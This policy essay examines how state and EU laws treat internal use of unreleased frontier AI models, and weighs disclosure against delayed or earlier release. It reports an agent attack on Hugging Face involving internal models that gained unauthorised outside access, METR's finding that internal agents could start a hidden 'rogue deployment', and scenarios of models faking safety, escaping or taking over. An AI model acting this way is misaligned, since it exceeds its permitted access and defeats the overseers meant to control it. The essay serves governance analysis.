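Neither the American state laws on advanced AI nor the EU's AI Act limits how long a company may use a model internally before releasing it. These laws mainly require companies to report risks, and most reporting on internal use is confidential. Outsiders therefore tend to learn about a model when the company announces it. They find out when staff began using it only if the company volunteers the date, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

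### What companies must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law treats a model as deployed when the company makes it available to a third party, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The company must then publish a report that includes the model's release date, but it need not disclose when staff started using the model.

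Internal use has separate rules. The company must publish a general framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot request these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns.

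The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines the word, so it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output. A model can also move from trial to routine use with no clear point at which the duty begins. The state sees only summaries, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in the law for checking them against the underlying data.

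Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the gaps. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for 42 days before giving it to partners, so that whole period could have fallen between two reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same rules on internal use, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also creates an office that can add reporting or publication requirements, so New York might be able to require companies to disclose internal deployment dates without passing another law. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

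Congress could still override some of this. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. It is unclear whether requiring quarterly reports on internal use would count as regulating development.

### Does EU law cover unreleased models?

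The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the market or puts an AI system into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo by Pistillo (2025) for Apollo Research, examines four ways of reading the Act to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper set out the main argument for covering it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Connecting a model to a company's code and computing clusters would probably count as building it into one.

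However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market or into service, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the scientific exemption, because its purpose is to make a product. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines count some use in internal processes as placing a model on the market. But purely internal processes that don't affect third parties or people's rights are generally outside the rules, and a company could argue that its research is such a process.

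The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has made the question urgent. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose own model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

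Some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations this month, with fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Even if the Commission wins, a ruling about agents that escaped from tests might not settle whether the Act covers everyday research with an unreleased model.

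Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign must report in detail on each powerful model, but only when they place it on the market. As Charnock and colleagues note, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

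The table lists the main duties that bear on internal use.

| Duty | When it applies | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| California, report on a new model | When a third party gets the model | The public |
| California, summary of internal risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, report on a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
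| New York, summary of internal risks | Every three months, from 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York, report on a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or the emergency authorities |
| EU Code, detailed model report | When the model goes on the market | AI Office |
| EU Code, report on a serious incident | At any stage of a model's life, if the Act covers the model | AI Office |

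None of these duties requires developers to tell the public when internal use started or how much it sped up research. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, is broadly favourable to the law but lists fully automated AI research among the challenges California still has to address.

### What fuller disclosure would look like

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organisation, access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used them, which was much more than the law requires. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

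METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its public release. Such assessments can cover models that never go on sale. But METR studied danger rather than research speed, and its summary gives no dates for internal deployment. METR's access also depended on the companies' cooperation.

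Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report regularly on their internal models. The reports would include scores on tests related to AI research, the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models, the kinds of tasks the models do, and how long they work without human guidance. They would also include what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews and roughly how many employees have access to the models. Developers would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

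These disclosures carry some risk. Details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and rivals might shift more computing to internal use if they learned that the company had done so. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details and giving the most sensitive information only to regulators or trusted auditors.

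*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Regulators would then hear about such a model when staff started to use it, rather than in the next quarterly report.

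The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further on AI research. Its October 2026 framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Companies can disclose when they opened a model to staff much more easily than how much it sped up their research. They know the date, and revealing it a few weeks later would give little away. Estimates of the speed-up are uncertain even inside the companies, so outsiders would also need the survey questions, usage data and test results behind them.

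### Why forecasts run late

A forecaster who looks only at released models will date each advance late by the length of the gap. For Mythos-class models the delay was 105 days, or 42 days for a forecaster who also followed Anthropic's announcements. For Model 2 the delay was at least 30 days even for a forecaster who followed announcements, and one who counted only released models would never record it.

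If the gap stays the same, a forecaster who relies on public models gets the rate of progress right but dates each milestone too late. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and models come out 3.5 months after staff get them. The best internal model can then do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best public one can. If the public trend points to automated AI research at the start of December 2027, the leading company will have it by mid-August.

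A growing gap also makes progress look slower to the public than it is, just as internal models are pulling further ahead of public ones. If the gap grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees 12 months of internal progress spread over 15 months. A doubling time of four months would then look like five.

The gap matters especially for forecasts of automated AI research, because the effects of that research begin when staff use the model. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20 per cent expected a public release. If the larger group is right, the trend in public models will stop being a useful guide around the time forecasters need it most. Some participants thought the news would get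 out anyway, because insiders leak milestones and companies like to boast.

To correct this error, forecasters need only a model's internal deployment date and some comparable test results, which a company could publish without releasing the model.

### The case against delaying release

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 note *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that disclosure is not enough. Its author tentatively recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

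The argument starts from how an AI system might take over, either for its own purposes or for a small group of people. A company first uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. The first model's goals shape the successor's. If those goals are bad, safety checks before the successor's public release would come too late, because the dangerous step would already have happened.

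In *AI 2027*, an internal model called Agent-4 automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5, but the catastrophe doesn't come until 2030.

Delaying release does other harm, according to the note. AI may advance faster than society can understand and respond to it, and only a few people have the most powerful tools. Outside safety researchers can't study the best models or use them in their work. The public goes without tools that might help people reason and coordinate. Sharing a model with selected partners provides some of the benefits of public release, but the AI Futures Project guesses that it misses most of them.

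The strength of this argument depends on how much research the internal models do. In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, so the part about takeover applies mainly to future models. The point about preparation already applies, though less strongly. The Hugging Face attack shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders before anyone considers selling it.

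The AI Futures Project makes the most radical proposal in a footnote. It thinks the best policy for models nearly or fully capable of automating AI research would be to release them publicly before using them for that research, which would reduce the calendar gap for research use to zero. A model too dangerous to release or use internally might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

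This rule would be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide which models were capable enough, and Anthropic was already less confident than before when it made a similar judgement about Mythos Preview. Companies also use early versions of a model to debug its own training, so regulators would have to decide whether this counts as AI research. Internal use also helps a company find out whether a model is safe, an objection the note acknowledges. The AI Futures Project would prefer companies to learn this in lower-stakes work first.

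### The case for delay

The most immediate reason to delay a release is to prevent misuse. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, and one that can help design a biological weapon could be far more dangerous. The note acknowledges that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It predicts that gradual releases will be safer in the longer term, because they show people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare. Long delays could also lead to a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public.

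This reply is reasonable for catastrophic risks over several years but less persuasive for ordinary cyberattacks in the coming months. The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But a wave of thefts and hospital shutdowns would be a good reason to wait a few weeks, even if it fell well short of a global catastrophe.

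Extra time is valuable to defenders if they can use it. Anthropic's partners had 63 days to look for flaws between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, but European defenders had less. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, in May Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos Preview's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 went on sale, that ENISA would get access to Mythos.

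A short delay would help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because they can patch software in days but developing a vaccine takes much longer. The author notes that attackers may have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without getting in defenders' way. This supports a delay until filters for such requests work well, but not an open-ended one.

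The author thinks the biggest disadvantage of early release may be that it would speed up rivals' AI research, and with it AI development as a whole. In reply, the author only guesses that the benefits are larger and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. But such blocks would also keep independent researchers from using the model for the work in which the company has its head start, so a company can't both fully protect its lead from rivals and give outsiders equal tools.

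The size of this problem, like the size of the head start, depends on how much the internal model speeds up research. If it speeds up research only slightly more than the models on sale, its release will help rivals only slightly, apart from what they gain by training on its answers. If it can do most AI research by itself, its release will help rivals a lot, but the company that keeps it will also have a large advantage.

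Another possible defence of delay is that companies could test models properly and never release an unsafe one. The author doubts that this would work with a system capable of taking over. Such a system might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back or escape from the company. Competition would also put companies under strong pressure to release such a useful system.

This is too pessimistic for current models, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in alignment tests. The reply is stronger for much more capable models, but a system that can fool its testers before release could also fool them before internal use. The author's main answer is to act one model earlier, when the system doing the research is weaker and easier to test.

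The author thinks it quite possible that delaying release would also be a first step towards slowing internal use. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own researchers' work with Astra while slowing the model's release, which is close to what the note recommends. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed a different approach, keeping future models for internal use only.

The note also criticises laws whose duties begin at release, including SB 53, because they could encourage companies to keep models internal for longer. This effect is probably small for SB 53, because a company can meet the release requirement with a system card it would usually publish anyway. Government restrictions on particular releases can have a larger effect, at least when the company's staff keep access to the model.

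### What each remedy does to the head start

The remedies can be compared using the earlier example, in which a calendar gap of 3.5 months puts a company 0.6 months ahead of an otherwise identical company that has to wait for the release.

| Remedy | Calendar gap | Head start over the identical company | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 months | 0.6 months | Outsiders remain behind and may not know it |
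| Release two months earlier | 1.5 months | 0.3 months | Less time for safeguards, and rivals' research speeds up |
| Start internal research use two months later | 1.5 months | 0.3 months | The company's research slows down |
| Release before any research use | None | None | Hard to define, and risky if the model is dangerous |
| Immediate access for independent researchers | 3.5 months for everyone else | 0.6 months | Someone has to choose the researchers and pay for their use |
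| Disclosure of dates and research speed | 3.5 months | 0.6 months | No direct effect on the head start |

Releasing a model earlier and starting internal use later shorten the gap equally, but the first speeds up AI development and the second slows it down. In those 3.5 months, the developer would normally make 5.6 months of progress and the other company 5. If the model is released two months earlier, the other company makes 5.3 months of progress. If the developer's staff start using it two months later, the developer's progress falls to 5.3 months. People who mainly worry about concentrated power may prefer an earlier release, while those who think AI is advancing too fast should prefer limits on internal use.

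Limits on internal use are harder to enforce because a regulator would have to rely on company records, inspections or whistleblowers to know what staff are doing. A company that accepts such limits alone also falls behind its rivals. Limits would work best if all the leading companies followed them and an outside body with access like METR's could check compliance.

The company could give independent researchers at universities and safety groups access to the model on the same day as its own staff. This would narrow the gap between them and the company while preserving the company's lead over rivals. Checks on identity and purpose would reduce the risk of misuse. These researchers would still have smaller budgets and fewer chips, which in an earlier example reduced their progress by 1.2 months a year, so the access programme would also have to provide computing power.

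The EU is already planning a "blueprint" for deciding who gets access to advanced models and on what terms, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The blueprint focuses on cybersecurity, so it may do little for people who study AI itself.

Disclosure doesn't reduce the head start, and could increase it if companies respond to each other's figures by putting more computing power into internal use. But it takes little effort, corrects the error in forecasts and gives governments evidence for deciding whether a stronger remedy is justified. It is also useful whichever side is right about early release. The most useful minimum would be the dates when staff first had restricted access and then wide access, a few test scores next to those of the best public model, and the data behind any claim about research speed.

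With the modest speed-ups of 2026, releasing a model two months earlier saves the other company only about a third of a month of progress, which is a poor reason to skip safety work. If internal models did most of the research, with a speed-up of 6.9 compared with 2.29 for public models, releasing two months earlier would save it about nine months of progress. Shortening the gap would then be far more valuable, but without disclosure, governments might not know that internal models were doing most of the research.
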